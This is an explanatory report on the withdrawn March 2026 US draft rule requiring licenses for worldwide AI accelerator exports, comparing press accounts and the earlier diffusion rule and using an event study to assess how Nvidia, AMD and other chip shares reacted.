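# How markets and industry reacted to the March 2026 US draft rule on global AI chip exports

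## What the draft rule would have required

In late February 2026 the US Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft regulation that would have required companies to get American approval to ship AI chips to almost any buyer in any country. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) made the plan public on March 5, and Commerce withdrew it on March 13. Investors, chipmakers and foreign buyers reacted to a draft that Commerce never published, and the news reports describing it do not agree on every point.

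The draft rule covered AI accelerators, the processors companies use to train and run AI models. Two American firms, Nvidia and AMD, sell most of them. Data center operators connect thousands of accelerators into a cluster that works on one job, and the size of the cluster largely determines how big a model its owner can train. The draft measured orders in units of the GB300, then Nvidia's latest accelerator.

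### Export licenses before March 2026

An export license is the US government's permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer abroad. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of controlled products and can require a license to send them abroad, move them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes this system in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

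According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, a chip either needs a regular license, qualifies for a license exception, or falls outside the controls. An exception lets an exporter skip or shorten the application if the sale meets certain conditions. The draft rule's exemptions would presumably have worked the same way.

A license requirement can block exports or allow them, depending on the review policy, meaning the presumption with which officials approach an application. According to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), BIS adopted a more favorable policy on January 13, 2026 for shipments from the United States to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The conditions included prior testing by an independent laboratory in the United States. The presumption of denial remained for the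 same chips shipped to China from a third country. The draft rule left similar room for review policy to vary. Axios' *Nvidia and AMD chips could be subject to U.S. approvals* pointed out that a worldwide licensing system could slow sales or become the means by which Washington speeds them up.

Exporters already needed licenses to ship the most advanced accelerators to about 40 countries. The United States began with controls aimed at China in October 2022. A year later it extended the license requirement to 43 more countries, according to *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank. US export law already listed these countries for national security concerns, missile technology or an arms embargo. The main worry was that buyers in third countries would pass the chips on to China; CSIS mentions Kyrgyzstan, where the chip trade had jumped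 from a very low base. The 2023 measures also barred shipments to a subsidiary anywhere in the world if its parent company was headquartered in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, according to The Express Tribune's *Biden cuts China off from more Nvidia chips, expands curbs to more*.

A data center operator in Japan, Germany or Brazil needed no license in practice, but a worldwide license requirement was still law. The outgoing Biden administration had issued it in January 2025 as part of the AI diffusion rule, with exemptions for close allies and a compliance date of May 15, 2025. Two days before that date, in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Trump administration told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement. But GAO found in May 2026 that the rule was still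 legally in effect, and BIS repealed it only in November 2026, with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The March 2026 draft would therefore have replaced one worldwide license requirement with another, although nobody had ever enforced the old one.

### Conditions by size of order

The diffusion rule sorted countries. The draft sorted orders, and the conditions grew heavier as the number of chips rose.

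According to Bloomberg, shipments of up to 1,000 GB300s would have gone through a fairly simple review, with exemptions for some of them. The Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce summarized Bloomberg's account in *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026).

Buyers of larger clusters would have needed preclearance from Commerce before they could apply for an export license. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* lists the accompanying conditions: disclosure of the buyer's business activities, openness about how the data center operates, and possible site visits by US officials. The published summaries mention no further thresholds within this middle range, so a regional cloud company that wanted 1,500 accelerators would apparently have been in the same class as a project with 150,000.

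The heaviest conditions applied when one company owned more than 200,000 GB300s in one country, and they required the host government to take part. The United States would have approved such exports only to allies that gave strict security promises and made a matching investment in US AI infrastructure. According to TrendForce, the draft set no matching ratio, which would have left the amount to negotiation. The United Arab Emirates had agreed to invest a dollar in the United States for each dollar at home to get its own chip licenses.

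Very few projects are that large. For comparison, Bloomberg cited the British company Nscale, which planned to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 accelerators at four sites in the United States and Europe. Even that program would probably have fallen below the top threshold, because some of the chips would have stayed in the United States and the draft counted the rest separately for each country.

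If Bloomberg's description is exact, counting by company meant that the investment condition weighed most on countries that planned to concentrate their computing power in a single company. Three operators with 150,000 accelerators each could have built in the same country, for a total of 450,000, without any of them reaching the threshold for the condition, but one national champion with 210,000 would have reached it. Officials could have closed this gap in a later version or in how they handled individual applications.

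### Where Bloomberg and Reuters differ

Alper and Nellis, two Reuters reporters, separately saw a document and published their account on the same day. They confirm that nearly everyone would have needed a license, with stricter conditions for larger quantities of chips. Several details differ, some in ways that would have mattered a good deal to buyers.

The two accounts of how the rule treated small orders are compatible, though Reuters makes it sound stricter. Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could have needed a license. An exemption would have required the exporter (Nvidia or AMD, for example) to monitor the chips and the buyer to run software that prevents them from joining other chips in a cluster. The software condition appears aimed at buyers who might connect many small exempt shipments to build a powerful machine, since a few hundred accelerators alone are of limited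 use for training the largest models. The press accounts leave open how the monitoring would work and who would pay for it.

The accounts differ on when foreign governments would have become involved. Bloomberg reported that the host government would be involved above 200,000 chips. Reuters reported that foreign firms seeking up to 100,000 chips would have had to provide government-to government assurances, like those Saudi Arabia gave to obtain advanced chips, and that installations of up to 200,000 could have led to visits from US export control officials. Reuters gave no lower limit for the assurances. A company that wanted 20,000 accelerators for a data center in Poland could therefore have dealt with Washington by itself on Bloomberg's account, with much disclosure. On Reuters's account, it might have needed its government to negotiate for it, a slower process outside the company's control.

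Reports also differed on the conditions for the largest orders. Bloomberg described both security commitments and matching investment as conditions. Alper and Nellis wrote that officials were considering investment in US data centers or security guarantees for exports of 200,000 chips or more. If either was enough, a friendly government might have met the condition by promising tight security and paid nothing, whereas Bloomberg's version would have required investment for every project of that size. Any estimate of what the draft would have cost foreign operators assumes the stricter reading, or at least that Washington would have pressed for money where it had the choice.

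The two newsrooms may have summarized the same text differently or seen different versions, and it is impossible to tell which without the text. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) reported that the draft ran to 129 pages and was the sixth that BIS had produced. Both accounts include a license requirement for nearly all exports of accelerators, inspections for large sites, and American investment as a bargaining item from about 200,000 chips upward. Both newsrooms also warned that the plan might change, and Bloomberg added that Commerce might shelve it "entirely".

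### Comparison with the AI diffusion rule

Like Biden's diffusion rule, the draft applied worldwide, but it differed from that rule in many other ways. Even so, much of the early reaction was that the Biden rule had returned, and an industry source told Axios that the draft was "diffusion 2.0".

The diffusion rule divided the world into three tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 allies, among them Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom. The bottom tier held China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo. Everyone else, from India and Poland to Saudi Arabia, fell in the middle and received a quota. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), a law firm's guide to the rule, explains how the quota worked. BIS counted computing power and not chips, in a unit with the name total processing performance (TPP):

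TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip handles. Officials would have added up the resulting total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips that a country bought. Each middle-tier country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP. Tom's Hardware equates this to 50,000 of Nvidia's older H100 accelerators, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. BIS would have presumed approval up to the limit and refused exports beyond it. A government that made satisfactory security commitments to Washington could have doubled its allocation.

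Large operators could avoid the quota by obtaining validated end user status. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for the universal version, a single authorization to build data centers anywhere outside the bottom tier. In return, it had to keep at least 75 percent of its controlled chips in the top tier, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies from the middle tier could apply for a national version, which covered specified locations.

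| | AI diffusion rule (January 2025) | Draft rule (March 2026) | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Unlimited chips, no license | License, with conditions that depend on the size of the order | Mayer Brown; Tom's Hardware |
| Middle-tier countries | License, with a quota of about 50,000 H100s per country, or 100,000 with a government agreement | License on the same size-based terms; no national quota in the press accounts | Tom's Hardware; TrendForce |
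| Countries under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial | No change for blacklisted countries such as Russia | Mayer Brown; Alper and Nellis |
| Small orders | Up to about 1,700 H100s per middle-tier buyer without a license, outside the quota | Simple review up to 1,000 GB300s; exemption tied to monitoring and anti-cluster software | Tom's Hardware; Alper and Nellis |
| Largest middle-tier buyers | Up to 320,000 H100s for a national validated end user under strict security rules | Above 200,000 GB300s: host government involvement, security promises, matching investment | Tom's Hardware; TrendForce |
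| Model weights | License for closed models above a training threshold | No provision | Mayer Brown; Alper and Nellis |

The chip numbers in the two columns are not directly comparable because the GB300 is newer and much faster than the H100.

Close allies stood to lose most. Alper and Nellis stress that the Biden rule started from the premise that close allies should escape most restrictions, a premise the draft dropped. A Japanese or German operator, free to buy any quantity under the old rule, would have needed preclearance to buy more than 1,000 GB300s. For middle-tier countries such as India and Poland, the draft would have replaced a fixed ceiling, beyond which exports were refused, with an open-ended negotiation. Removing the ceiling would have helped countries with large plans, but whether negotiation is better overall depends on how generous US officials turn out to be, and a quota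 at least lets a company plan.

China has little bearing on the comparison because the US had already put it under a separate policy, the January 2026 policy on the H200. At the time of the draft, H200 shipments to China had stalled over national security requirements.

The matching investment requirement was new. Tom's Hardware notes that the diffusion rule never required buyers to put money into American AI infrastructure. The older rule encouraged such investment indirectly. It required American cloud companies to keep half of their controlled chips in the United States, which tied their growth abroad to construction at home. The draft would have required foreign buyers or their governments to invest the money themselves.

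Model weights are the numerical parameters of a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run it. The diffusion rule required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations. The draft that Reuters saw did not cover model weights, so in this respect it was less restrictive for AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Commerce, the White House and the dates

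Commerce responded to the press reports the same day, March 5, in a post on X. It confirmed "ongoing internal government discussions" about turning the approach of its Middle East chip agreements into a formal policy. It also said it would not return to Biden's diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". Commerce did not deny any of the provisions that Bloomberg and Reuters had described. It came close to confirming the most contentious one, on investment in the United States, because the Gulf agreements had included such investment.

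The White House distanced itself from the draft. A senior official told Axios that it "does not reflect what President Trump has said on export controls" or the administration's wish to encourage exports of American AI technology. Another administration official called it a "very, very early set of ideas". The draft seems to have been further along than that, because the text was in its sixth version and a draft needs the signature of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, before it can leave the department. It may still have been early in the sense that the rest of the government had not agreed to it. The news on March 5 therefore suggested both that a formal system was coming and that the president did not want this version of it.

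The official record contains little detail. On February 26, Commerce submitted the rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the part of the White House budget office that reviews regulations before publication. The submission appeared as a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", after the administration's program for AI policy. A specialist blog, Chemical Facility Security News, reported it the next day in *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) but did not plan detailed coverage. Nothing in the public entry would have alarmed a chip investor. The government's regulatory agenda mentioned rescinding parts of the diffusion rule and a "more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad.

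According to Axios, the budget office had until Thursday, March 12 to return other agencies' comments. On Friday, March 13, its website changed to show that the review had ended and that Commerce had withdrawn the rule. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that evening that the notice gave no details. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* quoted a US official as saying, "This supposed rule was always a draft and remains a draft." Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) expected a revised version "sooner rather than later".

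## How Nvidia, AMD and other chip shares moved on March 5 and 6

Nvidia and AMD shares were down about 2% soon after Bloomberg reported on the draft rule on March 5. Nvidia recovered the whole loss before the market closed. The larger fall came the next day, when nearly all chip shares dropped. By March 10, Nvidia and AMD were both worth more than before the report.

### When the news reached the market

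Bloomberg had published its story by about 1:35 pm New York time on Thursday, March 5. Asianet Newsable's *US Reportedly Working On Draft Regulations For Power Over Nvidia, AMD Chip* (2026) relayed it then, at 12:05 am on March 6 Indian time. Asianet took the piece from Suresh (2026), who wrote it under the same headline for Stocktwits, a social network for small investors. The New York exchanges close at 4 pm, so investors had almost two and a half hours to trade on the news that day.

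Investors probably did not have all of the reporting before Thursday's close. Bloomberg's early version already mentioned matching investment, but the differing account from Reuters seems to have spread later. Gairola (2026), in *Trump Admin Weighs New Export Rules That Ties Chip Purchase From Likes*, summarized the Reuters account for the financial news site Benzinga at 10:12 pm. Bloomberg posted a third update of its story at 10:50 pm. Friday was probably the first full session in which investors could act on both accounts.

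### March 5: a fall and a recovery

Nvidia closed at $183.04 on Wednesday, March 4, according to Stock Alarm (2026), a stock-tracking site. It opened on Thursday at $181.17, down 1%, before news of the draft became public. The whole market was weak that day because the war in Iran had pushed up oil prices.

At 2:09 pm, about half an hour after the report began to circulate, *US Chip Export Rules Hit Nvidia, AMD, and AI Crypto Tokens* (Okoth, 2026) reported that Nvidia had fallen 1.8%, AMD 2.2% and the memory chip maker Micron 3.4%. Some cryptocurrencies connected with AI projects, such as Bittensor and Render, fell about 5%.

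Nvidia was down 1.8%, at roughly $179.75, shortly after 2 pm. It then gained about 2% in less than two hours and closed at $183.34, up 0.16% for the day. AMD recovered only part of its loss and closed at $199.45, down 1.3%, according to the price dashboard *Advanced Micro Devices Inc* (2026). Thursday's decline erased less than a quarter of AMD's 5.8% gain from the day before.

The major share indexes also finished well above their lows, and Briefing.com's *Oil surge pressures market despite late rebound* (2026) attributed the late recovery to reports that governments were trying to get oil tankers moving again. Chip share prices at the 4 pm close therefore do not show that investors had studied the draft and dismissed it.

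Nvidia's lowest price of the day was $177.88, 2.8% below Wednesday's close, which made the company worth about $125 billion less than the evening before. This is a deeper fall than the 1.8% Okoth reported, but it may not reflect the reaction to the news, because daily price tables don't show when the low occurred. Nvidia may have reached it in the morning, hours before the report, or in the afternoon after 2:09 pm. Without minute-by-minute trading data, Okoth's figure is the best available record of where Nvidia stood just after the news, and even that includes any losses from earlier in the day.

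The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks large US-listed chip companies, fell 1.2% on Thursday, twice as much as the broad S&P 500. AMD was among the stocks that lowered the index, while Nvidia rose slightly and Broadcom gained 4.8% after a good earnings report. Broadcom's gain was one of the largest in the sector, although the rule could have affected it too because it sells custom AI accelerators.

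The Nasdaq Global Semiconductor Index, by contrast, rose 0.4% on Thursday, according to the closing levels in FRED's *Nasdaq Global Semiconductor Index* (2026), a series from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. This is probably because the index includes companies that trade in Asia, where the exchanges had closed hours before Bloomberg published. Its Thursday change is therefore a poor measure of how investors reacted to the draft.

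### March 6: the larger fall

Nvidia opened on Friday at $179.84, 1.9% below Thursday's close. More than three fifths of the day's loss came overnight, while investors were taking in the Reuters account, a further rise in oil prices and an unexpectedly bad US jobs report. During the day the shares recovered to $182.76 at one point, within 0.3% of Thursday's close, and fell to $176.82 at another. They closed at $177.82, down $5.52, or 3.01%. AMD fell 3.52% to $192.43.

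Nvidia had about 24.3 billion shares, so a fall of $5.52 per share cut its market value by roughly $134 billion. By comparison, the company expected revenue of about $78 billion for the whole quarter. AMD's shares fell by a larger percentage, but it is a much smaller company and lost only about $11 billion in market value. Market value is the price of the last trade multiplied by the total number of shares, so these falls reflect how far investors revised the price of each company, and nobody paid or lost those amounts in cash.

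International Business Times Australia (2026) reported Nvidia's fall with the same figures and wrote that analysts, whom it did not name, attributed much of the pressure to Bloomberg's story. The losses elsewhere in the industry make that hard to accept without further evidence. Barchart's *Stocks Retreat on Inflation Concerns and a Weak US Job Market* listed the day's declines company by company:

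- more than 7% for Lam Research, and more than 6% for KLA and Applied Materials, which all make machines for chip factories;
- more than 6% for Micron;
- more than 5% for Intel, Arm and ASML;
- more than 3% for Texas Instruments, which mostly makes simpler chips.

Nvidia, the main seller of the products the draft covered, fell less than half as much as Lam Research. Barchart attributed the day's moves to oil and jobs and did not mention the draft. Marvell rose against the trend, gaining more than 18% after it forecast faster revenue growth.

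The Nasdaq Global Semiconductor Index fell 3.1% to 2,541.31 on Friday, so Nvidia moved almost exactly in line with the chip industry worldwide. The wider American market fell less. The S&P 500 closed down 1.3% at 6,740.02 and the Dow Jones Industrial Average closed down 0.9% at 47,501.55, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/6/2026* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite, which gives technology companies more weight, fell 361.31 points, or 1.6%, to about 22,388.

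A one-day fall of 3% was also not unusual for these shares in early 2026. Nvidia had had larger falls on three days since January 21. Two of them came right after it reported results on February 25, when it lost 9.4%, or about $446 billion, in two sessions. That was more than three times its loss on March 6. AMD had already had five worse days that year, including a 17% fall on February 4.

Trading volume does not suggest a rush to sell either. Investors traded about 189 million Nvidia shares on Friday, down from 199 million on Thursday. The average over the previous 20 sessions was about 197 million, according to Stock Alarm's tables, though heavy trading after the February results raised that figure. International Business Times Australia, however, described Friday's volume as well above average. About 34 million AMD shares changed hands on Friday, compared with an average of 39 million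 according to MarketBeat, a stock information site.

### The recovery before the withdrawal

The table shows closing prices from the last session before Bloomberg's report to the last session before Commerce withdrew the draft. The changes in market value assume 24.3 billion Nvidia shares throughout.

| 2026 | Nvidia close | Change | Change in Nvidia's market value | AMD close | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
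| Wed, March 4 | $183.04 | +1.66% | +$73 billion | $202.07 | +5.82% |
| Thu, March 5 | $183.34 | +0.16% | +$7 billion | $199.45 | −1.30% |
| Fri, March 6 | $177.82 | −3.01% | −$134 billion | $192.43 | −3.52% |
| Mon, March 9 | $182.65 | +2.72% | +$117 billion | $202.68 | +5.33% |
| Tue, March 10 | $184.77 | +1.16% | +$52 billion | $203.23 | +0.27% |
| Wed, March 11 | $186.03 | +0.68% | +$31 billion | $204.83 | +0.79% |
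| Thu, March 12 | $183.14 | −1.55% | −$70 billion | $197.74 | −3.46% |

Nvidia hit its lowest price of the period early on Monday, March 9, rather than on March 5 or 6. It opened at $176.83 and fell as low as $175.56, 4.1% below its March 4 level, but regained most of Friday's loss by the close. In the same session, AMD regained everything it had lost since March 4.

On Tuesday Nvidia rose above its price from before the report. Kumar (2026), in *US stocks close mixed as Nvidia, Intel rally keeps chip trade alive*, attributed the rise to its deal with the AI company Thinking Machines and rumors about a new AI platform. The global semiconductor index closed that day at 2,618.51, slightly above its March 4 close of 2,611.09. The S&P 500 closed at 6,781.50, still about 1.3% lower than on March 4. Chip shares had recovered sooner than the broader market, while the draft was still under review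 in Washington.

On March 12, after six sessions in which the draft was public and pending, Nvidia closed ten cents above its March 4 price and AMD closed 2.1% below its own. Commerce did not withdraw the draft until March 13, so the withdrawal cannot have caused the recovery, although some investors may have guessed that Commerce would drop the draft.

### Why the press figures differ

Press reports and price tables give different figures for Nvidia's reaction because they use prices from different times. The stock was down 1.8% on the afternoon of March 5, up 0.16% at that day's close and down 3.01% at the close on March 6. Reporters covering breaking news use the price at the time of writing, and many don't update it after the close. Okoth's article still lists prices from 2:09 pm on March 5 and uses "hit" in its headline to describe the rules' effect on Nvidia, although the stock closed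 higher that day.

The market first traded on the report on Thursday, March 5, and Nvidia closed slightly up that day. Asianet's article and Bloomberg's updated story are dated March 6 because of time zones. It was already past midnight in India, and Bloomberg's time stamp uses Coordinated Universal Time, five hours ahead of New York. A reader who goes by these dates would take Friday as the day of the news and attribute the whole 3.01% move to it.

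Smaller differences between reports come from rounding and early counts. Nvidia fell 3.01% on March 6, but Barchart listed it among the companies that lost "more than" 2%, which is true but makes the fall sound smaller. Briefing.com put the S&P 500's Thursday close at 6,832.70 in a note written 35 minutes after trading ended, while WTOP's figures for Friday imply a close of 6,830.71.

*Nvidia, AMD Stocks Take A Hit On Report Of AI Chip Export*, a Stocktwits story by Ramakrishnan, reported that both shares fell more than 4% after news of possible limits on AI chip exports, but that fall did not happen in March 2026. The story appears to describe an earlier Bloomberg report, from October 2024. It says the shares fell on a Tuesday, and March 5, 2026 was a Thursday. It also describes caps aimed mainly at Persian Gulf countries, while the draft rule covered the whole world. The story can be mistaken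 for an account of the March event because it is marked as updated on March 5, 2026 at 2:29 pm, less than an hour after Bloomberg's report on the draft rule began to circulate.

The time stamp does not show when Stocktwits published a story. The same date and minute appear on Shanthi's article *Why Nvidia, AMD Shares Are Slipping Premarket Today*, about the 15% share of China revenue that Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government in 2025, and on Suresh's genuine story about the draft rule, which Asianet had republished 54 minutes before the time shown. Stocktwits probably updated its whole site at that moment. Nvidia's share prices also rule out the 4% figure, since the day's low was 2.8% below the previous close on March 5 and 3.6% below on March 6.

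## How much of the fall the draft rule explains

Nvidia shares fell 3.01% and AMD shares 3.52% on March 6, the first full session after the news of the draft rule. The Nasdaq's fall accounts for roughly half of each loss. Chip shares usually move about twice as much as the market. An estimate that allows for this leaves a small part of AMD's loss unexplained and none of Nvidia's. The draft may not have caused the unexplained part, because investors also received news about oil prices, jobs and AI data centers in the same two days.

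### How an event study works

Economists use an event study to measure what a specific event did to the value of a company, as MacKinlay (1997) explained in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*. The method assumes that rational investors react at once, so that the share price soon after the news already contains its whole effect. MacKinlay states this condition openly. The difficulty is that the price also contains everything else that happened that day, and the analyst has to estimate what the share would have done without the event:

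expected return = alpha + beta × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the market. A share with a beta of 2 tends to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. Alpha is the share's average daily gain or loss when the market does not move. Analysts usually estimate both from about 120 trading days before the event. Alpha hardly matters over a day or two. A share that beats its index by 25% a year has a daily alpha of about 0.1%, so the calculations below set alpha to zero.

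The simplest version also sets beta to 1, so the abnormal return is the share's return minus the market's. EventStudyTools' *Expected return models*, a guide for researchers, recommends estimating beta in studies of short periods.

On March 6 the Nasdaq Composite fell 1.59% and Nvidia fell 3.01%. With a beta of 1, Nvidia's expected return was −1.59%, so its abnormal return was −1.42%. That is about $63 billion of the $134 billion in market value it lost that day.

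A realistic beta accounts for the rest of the fall. Infront Analytics' *Levered/Unlevered Beta of NVIDIA Corp*, a data page from spring 2025, gives Nvidia a two-year beta of 2.02. The expected return is then 2.02 × −1.59% = −3.21%, slightly worse than the actual return, so the abnormal return is +0.20%.

The table repeats the calculation for both companies and both days.

| | Actual return | Abnormal return, Nasdaq, beta 1 | Abnormal return, published beta | Abnormal return, PHLX, beta 1 |
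|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, March 5 | +0.16% | +0.4% | +0.7% | +1.4% |
| Nvidia, March 6 | −3.01% | −1.4% | +0.2% | +0.9% |
| AMD, March 5 | −1.30% | −1.0% | −0.2% | −0.1% |
| AMD, March 6 | −3.52% | −1.9% | −0.8% | +0.4% |

Gale Finance's *AMD* (2026) gives AMD a five-year beta of 2.03 against the S&P 500, so the table uses that index's falls of 0.56% and 1.33%. Applying the same beta to the Nasdaq as a rough substitute would give AMD −0.8% on March 5 and −0.3% on March 6.

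Published betas are uncertain. Infront Analytics calculates 2.22 for Nvidia over one year and 1.80 over three, and notes that the result depends on the period, the reference date, the index and the sampling frequency. A share dashboard, *NVIDIA Corporation* (2026), shows 2.38 without naming an index. These figures put Nvidia's abnormal return on March 6 between −0.2% and +0.8%. Infront measures beta against the Nasdaq 100, not the broader Composite. The Nasdaq 100 fell 1.5% that day, according to the daily newsletter *Markets Update* (Sethi, 2026), and using that figure brings Nvidia's abnormal return to almost exactly zero.

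A beta of 2 can't be used with the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which consists of chip companies and so already swings more than the market. A large chip company's beta against the index should be much closer to 1. Multiplying the index's 3.9% fall on March 6 by 2.02 would give Nvidia an expected loss of 7.9% and an abnormal gain of almost 5%, which makes no sense. The exact beta matters little here, because Nvidia's abnormal return on March 6 is positive for any PHLX beta above 0.77, and AMD's for any above 0.90.

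### Why the benchmark and the time window matter

Assuming a beta of 1, Nvidia did worse than expected against the Nasdaq on March 6 and better than expected against the PHLX index. The results differ because the Nasdaq comparison includes anything that hurt chip companies in particular, such as the draft rule or bad news about memory chips. The PHLX comparison removes whatever hit the whole industry, which may include part of the draft's effect. If investors feared that licensing would hold back data center construction everywhere, they would also have sold shares in makers of memory chips and chipmaking equipment. The index would then have fallen with Nvidia, and Nvidia's abnormal return would have left out that part of its loss.

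Both indexes also include Nvidia and AMD. Nasdaq's *PHLX Semiconductor* describes the index as weighted by market value, with some modifications, so its largest members influence the benchmark they are compared with. Nvidia can move broader indexes too. On February 26, 2026, its fall dragged the US market lower although most stocks rose, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Subtracting such an index's return from Nvidia's therefore removes a little of Nvidia's own loss.

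The length of the window changes the result even more. From the close on March 4 to the close on March 6, Nvidia lost 2.9% and the Nasdaq 1.8%, for an abnormal return of −1.0% with a beta of 1. If the window extends to March 12, the day before the withdrawal, Nvidia's abnormal return becomes +2.2%, because Nvidia was back at its old price and the Nasdaq was not. AMD's abnormal return goes from −2.9% to zero. The short window may end before investors had understood the news, since the Reuters account spread only on Thursday evening, but the longer one includes unrelated events, such as Nvidia's deal with Thinking Machines on March 10.

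The best window for measuring the draft rule's effect would probably be the half hour after 1:35 pm on March 5, but this would require minute-by-minute prices for both Nvidia and an index.

### Why one event gives a weak estimate

An abnormal return also has to stand out from the share's ordinary movements. The daily closes in *NVIDIA Corporation* show that Nvidia fell by more than 3.01% in 8 of the 78 sessions from November 10, 2025 to March 4, 2026, or about once every two weeks. AMD's fall of 3.52% was also ordinary, since *Advanced Micro Devices Inc* lists 11 larger falls in the same period.

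This count is a crude form of a test that *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* proposes for cases with one company and one event. The paper found that the standard test performed poorly on US share data from 2000 to 2007, both raising false alarms and missing real effects. Its alternative ranks the event-day return among the share's earlier unexplained returns. With total returns instead, Nvidia would have had to fall about 3.8% on March 6 to rank among its worst 5% of sessions, and AMD about 5.3%.

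Removing the market's movement from AMD's returns leaves most of their daily variation. Gale Finance puts the share's volatility at 58.3% a year, which corresponds to a typical daily move of 3.7%. AMD's correlation with the Nasdaq 100 was 0.54, so removing the part the index explains leaves a typical daily move of about 3.1%. By the usual standard, an abnormal return has to be about twice that size, or 6%, to rule out chance. AMD's largest abnormal return in the table, −1.9%, is well short of that.

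So the data cannot exclude an effect of 2% or 3% in either direction. Brav and Heaton, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, warn that studies of a single company detect only quite large effects. Unrelated news tends to cancel out when a study includes many companies that received similar news on different dates, but it stays in the estimate when the study covers one company on one day. They add that estimates that pass the test are too large on average, because an estimate is more likely to pass when chance or other news has enlarged it. This bias would affect anyone who picked March 6 as the event date because the fall was bigger that day.

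### Oil, jobs and data centers

The war with Iran dominated trading on March 5. US crude oil rose 8.4% to $80.97 a barrel, its highest close since July 2024, according to Briefing.com's *Oil surge pressures market despite late rebound*. Investors feared that expensive oil would raise inflation and keep interest rates high. The Dow fell as much as 1,160 points during the day and closed down 784, according to Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday, 3/5/2026* (2026). Technology did better than most of the market, gaining 0.4% thanks to software companies. That helps explain why the Nasdaq lost only 0.3% while the Dow lost 1.6%, so the size of that day's fall depends on which US index is used.

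Oil rose another 12.2% on March 6, to $90.86. Briefing.com's *Oil surge caps tough week for stocks* (2026) reported a 35.5% increase for the week. Qatar's energy minister had warned that all Gulf producers might have to shut down within days, and President Trump had demanded Iran's unconditional surrender.

The US jobs report came out the same morning. Employers had cut 92,000 jobs in February, while forecasters had expected a gain of about 60,000, and unemployment had risen to 4.4%. The weak figure coincided with a strike by health care workers and harsh winter weather, as Business Recorder's *Wall Street falls 1% as Middle East turmoil, weak jobs report weigh* (2026) noted, so part of the loss may have been temporary. The report still worried investors, coming on top of the oil shock. The Federal Reserve has no good response to a weak economy with high inflation, WTOP explained, because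 interest rates cannot fix both at once. The roughly fifteen economists and investment strategists whose comments Sethi collected that day spoke about oil, jobs, inflation and interest rates.

Oil and jobs affected the whole market, so an event study removes at least part of their influence. News about the AI industry is harder to separate from the draft. Three items stand out:

- Amazon said that drone strikes had damaged some of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which raised doubts about how fast companies would build in the Gulf.
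- South Korean lawmakers warned that the war could cut off helium, which chip factories need for cooling. The memory chip maker SK Hynix answered that it had enough in stock.
- Oracle and OpenAI dropped plans to expand a flagship data center in Texas.

*Tech Sell-Off Intensifies* (Lahiri, 2026), a market report from 1:45 pm on March 6, mentions the Amazon and helium reports alongside the draft rule. Lahiri counted "new U.S. export policy discussions" among the reasons for the fall in chip shares, and described the draft much as Reuters had. So at least some financial journalists thought investors were still reacting to it on Friday. Briefing.com's closing reports for Thursday and Friday do not mention the draft.

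Nearly half of the PHLX chip index's loss came in roughly the last two hours of trading, when the draft had been public for a full day and the broader market was holding steady. At the time of Lahiri's report, the PHLX was down a little over 2% and the Nasdaq close to 2%. By 4 pm the PHLX had fallen further, to a loss of 3.9%, while the Nasdaq had recovered slightly, to a loss of 1.6%. *Oil surge caps tough week for stocks* also describes selling in chip shares that picked up in the afternoon. Oracle fell sharply late in the session when Bloomberg reported on the Texas project, and Sethi linked the drop in chipmakers directly to that news.

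A cancelled data center means fewer accelerator orders for that site, and it may have fed a wider fear that AI companies were planning to build less. The cancellation explains the afternoon selling better than the draft does. But Nvidia was already down 1.9% when the market opened on Friday. The draft, oil and jobs may each have contributed to that earlier loss, and prices alone cannot show how much.

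Nvidia's H200 shipments to China had also stalled under a separate policy, so even investors who sold because of export controls may not have been reacting to the draft rule.

### The withdrawal as a second test

If the draft had lowered the value of Nvidia and AMD, its withdrawal should have raised their value again. Reuters reported the withdrawal at 4:43 pm on Friday, March 13, after the market had closed. The news therefore did not affect that day's trading, which made the timing unusually good for a test.

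Nvidia had closed at $180.25, down 1.58%. It slipped another 0.03% to $180.20 in after-hours trading, according to IBTimes Australia (2026). That price gives no sign of relief, though few investors trade at that time on a Friday, and it may date from before the news had spread.

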